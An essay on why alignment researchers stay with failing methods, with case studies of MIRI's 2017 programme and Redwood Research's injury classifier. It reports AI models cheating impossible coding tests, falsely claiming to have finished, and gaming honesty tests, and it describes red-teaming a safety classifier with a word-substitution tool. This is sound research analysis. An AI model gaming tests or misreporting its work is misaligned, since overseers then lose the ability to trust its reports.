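# Attachment to favoured methods in AI alignment research: what researchers do when a method fails, and what it costs the field

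## What attachment to a method means, and why failure is hard to see in alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Its methods include techniques for training, inspecting or supervising AI systems, and lines of theory about how such systems will behave. Many researchers spend years on a single method, and some build a research agenda, a connected programme of work, around one method or one view of the problem. Some methods work less well than hoped, and what researchers do next depends partly on the evidence and partly on other things, such as how long they have worked on the method and who pays them.

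Suppose two researchers, Ines and Karl, have each spent two years on a detector that should show when an AI system is lying, and both detectors have just failed a test. Ines finds that the test contained a kind of lie missing from her training examples. She carries on because more examples would probably fix that and she knows of no rival approach with better prospects. Karl has no such explanation, and if a friend pressed him he would admit that a colleague's approach looks better. He carries on because he has already put two years into the detector and everyone at work knows him for it. For the next six months, an observer would see little difference between what Ines does and what Karl does.

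Karl is attached to his method and Ines is not. Being attached to a method means being more committed to it than the evidence warrants, for whatever reason. An attached researcher can still turn out to have backed the right method. Working on something with a one-in-ten chance of success is reasonable if every alternative has a one-in-twenty chance, so neither stubbornness nor poor odds proves attachment. Calling someone attached is a claim about their reasons, which outsiders cannot see and which the person may not know either.

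The surplus has four common sources. The most obvious is past effort, since having spent two years on a method feels like a reason to spend a third. Another is identity, because a researcher who thinks of himself as the inventor of a method loses part of that identity when he drops it. The third is emotion, which includes both fondness for the method and aversion to other methods. Finally, career and funding ties keep people working on a method when their job, students or grant depend on it.

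In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, first published in 1890, the geologist T. C. Chamberlin compared a researcher's feeling for a theory to a parent's feeling for a child. He thought this affection begins as soon as the researcher offers an original explanation that seems to work. From then on, the researcher unconsciously picks out the facts that fit and neglects the ones that don't, until the tentative theory becomes a ruling one that directs the search for facts. Chamberlin was describing what he had seen among naturalists and measured nothing. But if the affection does begin before the researcher has invested much, it must be something other than regret over past effort.

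*The Field of AI Alignment*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), illustrates the aversion with an imagined newcomer called Carol. She reaches the core of a hard problem, doesn't see within a few seconds where to start, and reflexively turns back to something easier. She finds reasons afterwards, and if a colleague argues her out of one, she finds another. Wentworth concedes that he is speculating about other people's thinking and that many of them would call him unfair.

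Career and funding ties are a little different, because they can keep a researcher on a method even when she isn't mistaken about it. She may know quite well that the method is failing and stay because her grant pays for nothing else. Better arguments won't get her to switch, but she might if her funder let her change topic.

### Sunk cost and escalation of commitment

A sunk cost is time, money or effort already spent that cannot be recovered, so it should not affect the next decision. Suppose Karl needs another 12 months to finish his detector and gives it a 10 per cent chance of working. His colleague's approach would also take him 12 months, starting from scratch, but he gives it a 25 per cent chance of an equally valuable result. He can't recover the 24 months he has already spent on the detector whichever he chooses, so he should compare only the two chances of success. If he stays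 with the detector to avoid feeling that he wasted two years, he accepts a chance of success that is 15 percentage points lower.

Past work matters if it changes the work that remains. Suppose those 24 months left Karl with software and skills that cut the remaining work to 3 months. The detector then offers 10 per cent for 3 months, or about 3.3 points a month, against about 2.1 for the rival. He should finish it first and then start on the other approach. People who defend a long-running agenda often argue that it would be silly to stop now that they have the tools. The argument is sound if the tools do reduce the remaining work, but that is a factual question, and Karl is not the best person to answer it.

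Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Karl stays with the 12-month plan, a second test goes badly, his estimate falls from 10 per cent to 5, and he hires two assistants. This can be the right decision, for example if the test went badly only because the experiment was too small and more staff would fix that. It is a sign of attachment when Karl hires them because he now needs a bigger success to justify what he has already put in. Psychologists and management researchers have run experiments on both patterns for decades.

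### Four things people call failure

In his calculations, Karl assumed that he could estimate his method's probability of success and would recognise a bad result. Neither assumption is safe in alignment research, partly because people use the word "failure" for four different events.

One is a theoretical counterexample, a situation worked out on paper in which the method would give the wrong result even if everybody carried it out perfectly. Suppose a method rewards an AI system whenever the cameras show that a diamond is still in its vault. A system that tampers with the cameras earns the same reward as one that guards the diamond. (Sensor tampering is also the problem that stops Wentworth's Carol.) A counterexample like this shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often the bad situation would arise or whether a patch could fix it.

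Losing to a baseline is an experimental result. A baseline is a simpler existing method that researchers compare a new one against. If Karl's detector catches 80 of 100 planted lies, and a second AI system that only reads the transcript catches 85, the detector works, but there is no reason to use it for that job. The detector might do better than the second system on a different job.

A method can also improve every year and still fail because it is too slow, for example if it needs fifteen years and its users have five. But that judgment depends partly on a forecast of how much time they have, and a new forecast can reverse it even if no one has learned anything new about the method.

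A method can also fail by succeeding on a measure that turns out not to matter. This kind of failure is hard to recognise because it looks like good news at the time. For example, a team might raise a model's score on an honesty test from 70 to 95, publish the result, win a grant, and learn two years later that the model had become good at recognising the test.

Disputes over whether a method has failed often confuse these kinds of failure. A critic points to a counterexample, a defender points to rising scores, and both are right about different things. The remedies also differ. Researchers might repair the method after a counterexample, use the baseline if it performs better, or add people if progress is slow. If the measure was wrong, the results on it were never evidence of progress.

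### Why alignment research blurs them

The systems that worry alignment researchers most do not exist yet. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explain that nobody can safely test a very advanced AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm. Researchers therefore rely on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal they cannot test directly. These include honesty tests, experiments on models that someone has deliberately given a flaw, and probes that read a network's internal signals. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues write mainly about using AI agents as alignment researchers, but they say this problem affects human researchers too. Progress is easier to measure in work on making AI more capable, where developers train a model, score it on a benchmark,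 adjust and repeat. Charlie Griffin (2026), a colleague of Bowkis and Buhl, suspects in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may simply lack tasks whose outcomes anyone can check safely.

This gives someone defending a method a decent reply to almost any bad result. They can answer a counterexample by saying that no real system has ever behaved that way. If a baseline outperforms the method, they can say that it does so only because current models are weak and easy to read, and that this will change. Either reply might be true, and no experiment available today would settle it.

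Some alignment methods can still be tested, because present models misbehave in ways that researchers can count. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for coding tasks that are impossible to complete: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. A method for reducing cheating can be tried on such tasks and can fail. If it succeeds, it is still unclear how much researchers can infer about a far more capable system.

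Many methods also have no ground truth to check them against. If a technique reports that some part of a neural network represents "deception", nobody can look up whether it does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how well people can judge it. The easiest to judge is work where the only question is whether a number went up. Next is normal science, which has experiments, predictions and proofs, and last is conceptual research, where people have little to go on except thinking about it. Carlsmith puts a lot of alignment work under normal science and is fairly hopeful about it. If he is right, failure can be easier to see in experiments on present models than in arguments about future systems, which may never visibly fail.

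That helps less than it seems to with the decision Karl faces. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing which research directions deserve more work among the tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement makes systematic errors. Even if every experiment in a programme gives a clear result, it can still be unclear whether to continue the programme. Ten encouraging papers may also provide little more evidence than one, because results that share assumptions and methods can all be wrong together.

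Chamberlin wrote that scholars could stay attached to a ruling theory as long as they studied intangible things, because they could bend such "plastic" subject matter to fit the theory. This became harder once they turned to things with rigid properties. Even then, a failed theory may last for years. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, published 18 years later, discredited the idea. Alignment researchers often have no comparable experiment to run.

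The field is also small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety has about 600 full-time equivalents, based on staff pages, LinkedIn and, by his own account, intuition. A reader who compared his successive estimates thought the true number might be 50% higher, or double. Even double would leave very few people working on each method. McAleese lists only three active organisations, with eight people in total, under agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. In a specialism that small, many of the people best able to say that a method has failed would lose their jobs over it.

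Money comes from few hands. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main grantmakers gave in 2025, and the total comes to roughly $566 million. About $409 million of that, or 72 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The shares are rough, because some grants appear in two rows, and the list covers neither governments nor research inside AI companies. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, has government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, so the dependence on one donor has probably eased. Social ties add to it all the same. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings, where groupthink can pass for truth. (Transformer takes most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.)

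Funding can keep a weak method going even if nobody is attached to it. Wentworth imagines Alice, who works on a hard problem for a few months, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob picks an easier problem, gets small tangible results, feels that he is making progress, and has his grant renewed. His funders can see that he has results, but they can't easily measure whether those results bear on the danger from AI. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob. Wentworth thinks it already has, which many researchers dispute. Even if he is wrong about that, funding can still work this way, so a method's survival alone doesn't show that researchers are attached to it.

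Finally, many alignment researchers believe they are working to a deadline, the arrival of AI systems too capable to control. Carlsmith counts running out of time as a way to fail even when the research itself is good. The belief also discourages people from recording what didn't work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might well think "We can't be standing around writing." Since nobody knows the date, researchers can easily adjust their estimates to suit their work, and someone with a slow method has a motive to expect a late deadline. *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history of the field, points out that the future could go so many ways that a researcher can nearly always find a scenario in which his work matters, and that incentives or a strong wish to have an impact will steer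 him towards it.

Partly for these reasons, methods seldom end visibly. In the records behind *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, research directions mostly merge into others or have no further events listed. Value learning, the attempt to have AI systems infer what people want, has no recorded event after 2021, yet papers on it keep appearing. The dataset's compiler warns that the counts reflect what was collected, so a gap may only mean that nobody recorded the work.

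### What researchers can do after a failure

Researchers whose method has run into one of these failures can respond in five ways. They can abandon the method, usually by making a pivot, which means moving their main effort to another method or problem. They can correct the record, whether or not they continue with the method, by publishing the negative result (a test in which the method did not do what they expected) or withdrawing an earlier claim. They can repair the method to meet the particular objection, persist with it unchanged, or dispute that it failed. Any of these may be the right response to the evidence, and an attached researcher could choose any of them except, presumably, abandoning the method.

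Five cases show these responses in practice: the 2017 research programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); Redwood Research's classifier for injuries in fiction; sparse autoencoders, a tool for analysing what goes on inside a neural network; AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

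## MIRI's 2017 research programme and its abandonment

MIRI, a small American nonprofit, has changed its main activity at least five times since 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it that year to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. When Yudkowsky studied how to make such a system friendly to people, he concluded that the assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment.

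From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI's staff mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clearer reasoning. They turned to mathematical research in 2013, mostly on agent foundations, and in 2017 moved their main effort to new engineering-heavy projects. The leaders gave up on those projects in 2020. Since 2023, MIRI has put policy and communications first.

### What the two research programmes tried to do

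The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) explains the worry behind agent foundations. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent system would by default have a reason to take resources that people are using. MIRI's researchers thought nobody could reliably prevent this without first understanding what it means for a machine to have a goal or to reason well.

Textbook theories of decision-making treat the decision-maker as separate from the world it reasons about. A real AI system is part of that world and much smaller than it, and may have to reason about itself. This raises several problems. If a system can write its own successor, researchers need to know under what conditions the successor will keep the properties that made the original safe. The original can't predict in detail what a smarter system will do, so it would need general reasons to rely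 on the successor, and researchers would like to know what those reasons could be. Another problem is how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. MIRI's researchers made some progress on this with a theory called logical induction.

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described the aim of this research in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The research was not supposed to produce a design for a safe AI. Soares gave the example of infinity. At ten, like the best mathematicians of 1700, he was confused about what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had resolved the confusion and he could learn from them. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such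 as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a task.

The 2017 programme had the same aim, but its researchers wrote software to test their intuitions. Developers build today's neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's huge set of numerical settings in small steps to reduce its errors. Nobody chooses the mechanism that results, and it is hard to read. Soares and his colleagues thought that a very capable system built this way would be too opaque to align. They therefore looked for a different low-level basis for optimisation that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but be transparent from the start. They also wanted to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent in this way, and to put deeper alignment problems into running programs than anyone had before. The new systems didn't have to be fast or easy to use, and Soares said they would not be sorting images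 any time soon.

The new projects appealed to MIRI partly because more money could speed them up. They could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI roughly doubled its research team in two years, to a planned 20 people by early 2020.

### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the people involved expected the research to "die soon", and that some thought it might eventually lead to progress on the whole list of basic alignment problems. He also admitted that, for the moment, they had to judge progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding could do.

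By December 2019 he was disappointed that progress had been slower than he expected and that the exciting results had not come. But he felt a little less confused each week, which gave him a sense of steady progress, and he expected better results before too long. MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

This looks like escalation of commitment, since the results were disappointing and the plan was to hire more people. It could still have been reasonable, because the leaders believed that they had too few staff and that hiring more would speed up the work. The decision is hard to defend or attack because in 2019 Soares had no concrete result he could use to judge whether he was making progress. Researchers who are making progress feel less confused each week, but so do those who are tidying up a framework that will never be useful.

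A year later Soares had changed his mind. In MIRI's (2020) strategy update that December, he wrote that the project had "largely failed", and explained that he meant neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. So the failure he described was a loss of confidence by two people, and he mentioned no test that the method had failed. He was uncertain whether the cause was MIRI's poor implementation, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put the news more mildly, reporting less concrete progress than expected and a scaling back.

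These causes would call for different responses. If MIRI had carried out the work badly, a better team could succeed with the same theory. If the subject was very hard, the same team might need another twenty years. If the theory was wrong, nobody should pursue it. Three years of work by a sizeable group had not shown which cause was responsible, and even a failed project should teach more than that.

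MIRI stopped partly because the work was going slowly. Soares argued that the field has a deadline, and that researchers whose work is going too slowly to meet it do better to switch to something with a real chance of being ready for the first human-level systems. The argument is sound if the deadline is about right, but people at MIRI disagreed about when it would fall. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that human-level AI was nine years away, but one person said 52. If that person is right, MIRI may have dropped its slow methods decades too early.

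Some of the project's staff left because MIRI's leaders were moving away from the work that suited them. Others stayed and tried to rescue the project, for instance by looking for mistakes in how the team had approached the research, and others explored different ideas. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and the rescue work continued at a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022.

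MIRI's spending didn't fall at once either. It had budgeted about $6.8 million for 2020 but expected to spend slightly above $7.4 million, mostly because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) later put the 2020 figure at $7.7 million, the highest from 2019 to 2024. It gives the lowest as $5.4 million in 2022, about 30 per cent less, after the institute had scaled back.

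MIRI's finances also made it easier to admit failure. It had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, roughly two-thirds of its support, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans first. Being so frank would have been riskier for a doctoral student or a group with six months of funding left. Still, many well-funded groups would have kept quiet, and Soares could easily have called the project a valuable foundation for future work.

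### Undisclosed research and the missing negative result

Hardly anyone outside MIRI could tell whether he was right to stop. In 2018 the institute had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results stayed inside unless someone explicitly decided to release them. The public knew only the 2017 programme's general themes and that MIRI's researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language. Shlegeris said in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* that his technical work was mostly on these undisclosed projects and involved thinking about various kinds of maths and implementing things.

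Soares defended the policy by arguing that it was very hard to know in advance whether an insight would speed up AI. He compared ideas that carry little danger of this to interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and makes nothing run faster. Others might be more like probability theory, which can't sort pictures by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. He also said that researchers, himself included, had been shying away from ideas they might have to keep quiet about, and that they thought more freely in private.

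He also said that MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, would get less scientific feedback from outsiders, and would give donors less information to judge it by. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but still expected research to be faster overall. One reader, commenting under *On MIRI's new research directions*, found the policy quite sensible as a way of staying focused.

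Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, came to the opposite view about speed. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that secret research lacks the feedback loops of public research and that, in his impression, this slows it down significantly. He also said he never knew what was supposed to happen if MIRI did come up with something good. His account isn't conclusive, because he had just lost his job there and much of his own work had been public. But the 2017 programme fits his view, since the group went on for three years feeling less confused and few people outside it could have told them otherwise.

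The secrecy also kept other researchers from learning most of what the failure could have taught them. MIRI corrected the record about its hopes, which is more than many groups do, but it published no negative result. A team that now wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent cannot find out what MIRI built, how far it got or where it failed, and no one can argue in detail that Soares gave up too soon.

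This was still contentious five years later. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of recent outputs with their costs, suggesting that MIRI could give just the hours worked and the general type of project where the details were dangerous. An employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the main reason MIRI published no exhaustive list. The employee said MIRI wanted to be free to try odd things without justifying each one, and that donors who preferred to buy a known product should give it less. Pressed for examples of failures, the employee named a research push that had "resulted in (essentially) nothing" but said it had been absolutely the right bet. The employee dated it to 2020 and 2021, so this was presumably the end of the 2017 programme. The employee also thought MIRI's estimates of its own chances were pretty well calibrated.

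Both claims could be true. A project that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth trying, and a group that gives each of its projects a ten per cent chance should expect about nine in ten to fail. To check MIRI's estimates against its results, an outsider would need the dated estimates and a list of the projects, and MIRI hasn't published either in a form that would allow this.

### Pessimism about other people's methods

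MIRI said in its 2020 statement that becoming more pessimistic about its own research directions had not made its leaders less pessimistic about the alternatives. It added that its next directions would probably not resemble those popular elsewhere.

This is not illogical, since the failure of one method doesn't make the others any better. But the leaders had judged other people's methods partly by their own sense of what was promising, and that sense had just been wrong for three years. How much they should have revised their low opinion of others depends on why their own project failed. If they had carried it out badly, the failure was no evidence about anyone else's work. If alignment was harder than they had thought, they should have become more pessimistic about everyone's work. If the theory was flawed, they had reason to trust their judgements of theories less, including the unfavourable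 ones. Soares couldn't say which of these had happened, so he should have become somewhat less sure of his view of the rest of the field. The change should perhaps have been small, because his mistake had been too much hope, and it would be odd to correct that by becoming hopeful about something else.

The leaders were more pessimistic than the staff. In the same year Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, wrote an overview of 11 leading proposals for building safe AI with methods close to existing ones, covering the pros and cons of each. The statement lists this work among the year's highlights without explaining how the leaders weighed it.

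### What became of agent foundations

In 2020 MIRI was scaling back the projects it had begun in 2017 but was still pursuing its older work on agent foundations, according to a MIRI employee. The employee was correcting a reader who, in an online discussion soon after the 2020 statement, had taken it to mean the end of agent foundations, as people often do. The two lines of work had run side by side from the beginning. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that the institute was exploring new directions while continuing to push on agent foundations. The work that MIRI called its most interesting public research of 2020 was of the older kind. Scott Garrabrant had proposed a new way of drawing the line between an agent and its environment, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can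 consider.

MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June 2024 and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. The senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or keeping it as an independent group within MIRI's legal entity with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. They praised the team's work warmly. As in 2020, their objection was that the work was too slow for the deadline they believed in, although no counterexample had turned up and no baseline had beaten it.

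Demski said more bluntly that MIRI had eliminated the team. He had been out of work for a little over a month, had not found funding, and had opened an account where readers could pay for his research directly. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue roughly what he had been doing, and he planned to, working mainly on the problem of self-modifying systems. A supporter of the team, commenting under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), said that a new organisation set up for several former members had applied for a grant and received relatively little. These events make it less surprising that McAleese counted so few people in organisations devoted to agent foundations.

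It is unclear whether Demski is attached to his method. He carried on after his employer, MIRI, lost hope in it, and at some personal sacrifice. But MIRI's objection was about time, and he may have a different view of how much is left or of what a small chance is worth. Some people at MIRI were among those who advised him to continue. Another employee explained in the same discussion that the leaders didn't have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it themselves, though that employee thought it was good that it existed. A critic there didn't understand why MIRI wouldn't pay for this research when it now wanted governments to halt AI development to gain time for it.

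### The turn to policy, and a dissent

MIRI had announced that larger change of course in January 2024. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. The abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had surprised some of its staff, and policymakers and the public had taken warnings of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI expected. Its leaders still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but they thought everything else they knew of was even less likely to.

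This reversed the position Soares had set out in 2018, that MIRI was only doing research and that its advantage did not lie in outreach. One person at MIRI dissented in a note attached to the announcement. The dissenter agreed that a push on policy could help in the short term but thought that research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more empirical researchers. This person thought the field lacked technical work, for example on how to write safety standards, that could persuade government advisers and decision-makers at AI companies. The leaders went ahead anyway, but they published the objection, which at least shows donors that people who knew the institute well could dispute the choice.

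By late 2025 the change was nearly complete. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years, to raise $6 million. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and planned to hire for its communications and governance teams. It wanted to produce less new material itself, help others raise the alarm, and turn its draft of an international agreement into detailed proposals for politicians. It continued to support "a small amount" of technical alignment research.

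### A change of mind or a change of method

Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive shortly before the 2024 announcement, wrote in it that MIRI should keep its identity small. He said that if a typical MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, people there should simply drop it and move on.

MIRI's leaders gave up a programme they had described as exciting two years earlier, said publicly that it had failed, and later parted with a team they had set up themselves. They also took up the outreach they had once left to others. Attachment to a method is hard to find in this record after 2020, and when Yudkowsky reversed course in the early 2000s, he changed his beliefs as well as his method. A commenter in the 2024 discussion suggested that MIRI's advocacy would be more credible if it emphasised that reversal more.

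Since that early reversal, however, MIRI's leaders have consistently believed that smarter-than-human AI will very probably be dangerous unless someone solves a very hard problem first. A critic commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quoted Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk* magazine. Collier argued that modern AI differs fundamentally from the hand-coded systems Yudkowsky described in 2008, but that the core of his story had not changed at all. She noted that deep learning systems learn from human writing, which might give them something of human values.

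An employee replied that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. In the employee's view, the argument rests on how powerful a system is and whether anyone can pin down its goals, and deep learning makes pinning them down harder because developers grow these systems without understanding them. The critic had also claimed that Yudkowsky once expected older, symbolic methods to prevail. Another commenter cited a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky rejected the classic version of those methods, and the critic later said he had misremembered important details of his exchanges with MIRI staff. This weakens the critic's account of what Yudkowsky believed, but it doesn't answer Collier.

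On a charitable reading, MIRI revised its views honestly. The failure of the 2017 programme does not suggest that powerful AI is safe, and if anything it is mild evidence that alignment is hard. People who keep a belief through several changes of plan may have had no reason to drop it.

The less charitable reading is that MIRI's leaders interpreted each failure according to a belief they already held, which the programme could not test. They thought that systems built by gradient descent could not be aligned, so they looked for a replacement. When the replacement failed, they could have asked again whether that belief was right, but they concluded that nobody should build the systems at all. Success would have given them no more reason to revisit the belief, because it would have shown only that MIRI could build an alternative, which doesn't establish that one was needed.

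Outside criticism might have served that purpose, but people disagree about how much MIRI has engaged with it. One commenter in the 2024 discussion guessed that Matthew Barnett, a persistent sceptic, had put about a hundred times as much effort into engaging with MIRI as MIRI had into engaging with him. Another replied that MIRI had held more public dialogues with its critics than almost any other organisation in the field.

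There is good evidence that MIRI has updated honestly about its methods. There is much less evidence that it does so about its worldview, because its leaders have not said what they would expect to see in the next few years if they were wrong. The employee who answered Collier's criticism pointed to predictions that had come true, such as AI systems deceiving people and exploiting flawed measures of success. Those should count as some evidence for the worldview. But as another commenter objected, the claim in the book's title is much narrower than "alignment is hard", and one can accept all of those predictions and still doubt that everyone dies.

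## Redwood Research's injury classifier and the correction of its first report

By August 2021 Buck Shlegeris, who had worked on MIRI's undisclosed projects, was at another nonprofit, Redwood Research. He and his colleagues were trying to build an AI system that could continue any story without anyone in it getting hurt. Redwood described the project while it was under way and published the paper, the data and the trained model. Within months it told readers that its first report had been too positive. Outsiders can therefore examine this failure more closely than they can examine MIRI's.

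### A rehearsal for very high reliability

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that a model handles badly, add them to its training data with the right answers, retrain it, and repeat the process on the new model. Redwood was interested in settings where a single mistake could be catastrophic. An AI system might pass every ordinary test and still do something disastrous in a rare situation that never came up in training. By searching for such situations, developers may be able to correct the behaviour before it causes harm.

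In Redwood's proxy task, a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces a physical injury. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the system discards the sentence and the language model tries again. Redwood used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because people recognise injuries fairly easily but nobody can define them in code. Its rules excluded damage to robots and skeletons, and its labellers had to ask whether harm to vampires and the Terminator counted.

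In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris (2021) described the first goal as a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. Once the team knew of no more failures, it would offer a bounty to anyone who found one. Filtering was not supposed to make the stories worse, so human judges should prefer the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one about half the time. Shlegeris was less sure how reliable the system had to be, but he suggested aiming for enough nines (99.9 per cent, 99.99 per cent and so on) that the team would have to invent something new. In September 2021 the team's favourite classifier still allowed a sentence in which the narrator drops a baby while running.

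### What the 2022 paper measured

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) began with a classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt plus a continuation. They then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 snippets by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would score as safe. GPT-3 then paraphrased these to produce another 12,514. In the last round, contractors produced 4,904 rewrites with a search tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the attacks so far, removing an equal number of ordinary snippets so that no classifier had more data than another.

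The paper's latest version gives these results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Injuries missed in ordinary snippets | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find an injury the classifier missed. On ordinary snippets, it made no measurable difference compared with a baseline classifier that had a similar threshold and no adversarial training. The team collected 100,033 new ordinary snippets, and labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them. Even the baseline missed only two of these, because the team had set a very strict threshold that blocked any sentence with an estimated probability of injury above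 roughly 0.2 per cent. This threw out about a quarter of the harmless snippets but barely affected the quality of the stories, and judges preferred the filtered sentence 49.4 per cent of the time.

The failures that contractors found also seemed to become milder. The worst sampled failure of the original classifier was a snippet implying that a character had lost a hand. The worst for the final classifier described a woman meeting her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died. But this comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per classifier.

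### From the announcement to the retrospective

Redwood announced its results on 5 May 2022, before it had measured how long contractors took without the tool. It led with the gain in robustness and described the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training but means to misbehave later. Redwood also said that adversarial training had not helped on ordinary stories, so a careful reader could have worked out how modest the results were.

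One reader asked whether the project had worked, since he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and saw only a doubling. Daniel Ziegler, who led the team, replied as dmz that he had also hoped for more and wished the announcement had said more about this. He thought the team had made more progress on attack than on defence, partly because the model was small and had only 4,900 examples to learn from.

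Another reader objected to the claim that the search tool made failures about 1,000 times easier to find. Redwood had compared contractors using the tool with random sampling, when it should have compared them with contractors searching without it. The team ran that experiment and added it to the paper. Ziegler had guessed that the tool made attacks about ten times faster, but the measured speedup was about 1.5 times against the original classifier and 1.7 times against the final one. The team rounded this up to "twice as fast" when it next wrote about the project.

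In August, Ziegler told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing". Ziegler (2022) published the full correction on 17 September in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, where he wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim. Failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had neither made them rarer nor removed the worst ones. In about 40 minutes, Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, had used the tool to write a story in which a tender scene in a garden ends with a man's eyes exploding and his instant death. The classifier gave this story a 0.10 per cent probability of containing an injury, which was low enough to pass.

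Ziegler also doubted part of the measured gain. He suspected that the classifier had mostly learned to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' snippets and had not necessarily become more reliable on anything else. He wrote that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. Redwood added a note at the top of the original announcement, calling its tone "overly positive" given the somewhat weak results.

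All this took four and a half months, and the team corrected its own claim. Oliver Habryka, reviewing the retrospective later, praised the team for not doubling down and thought Redwood had made no similar error since. He wasn't a complete outsider, since he had given the team feedback on a draft. Nathan Helm-Burger thought the team was perhaps being too hard on itself, because the task might be unfinished rather than failed.

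### Why this was not a clean negative result

In the retrospective, Ziegler also acknowledged that the project had not shown that adversarial training fails, and he listed several choices that might explain the outcome. The classifier had not learned from the attacks. When the team tested it on held-out rewrites with an ordinary 50 per cent cut-off, it classified more than 99 per cent as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. It had also told them to push the classifier's score as low as they could. They did this by writing borderline cases, so the classifier had no training on anything like the exploding eyes.

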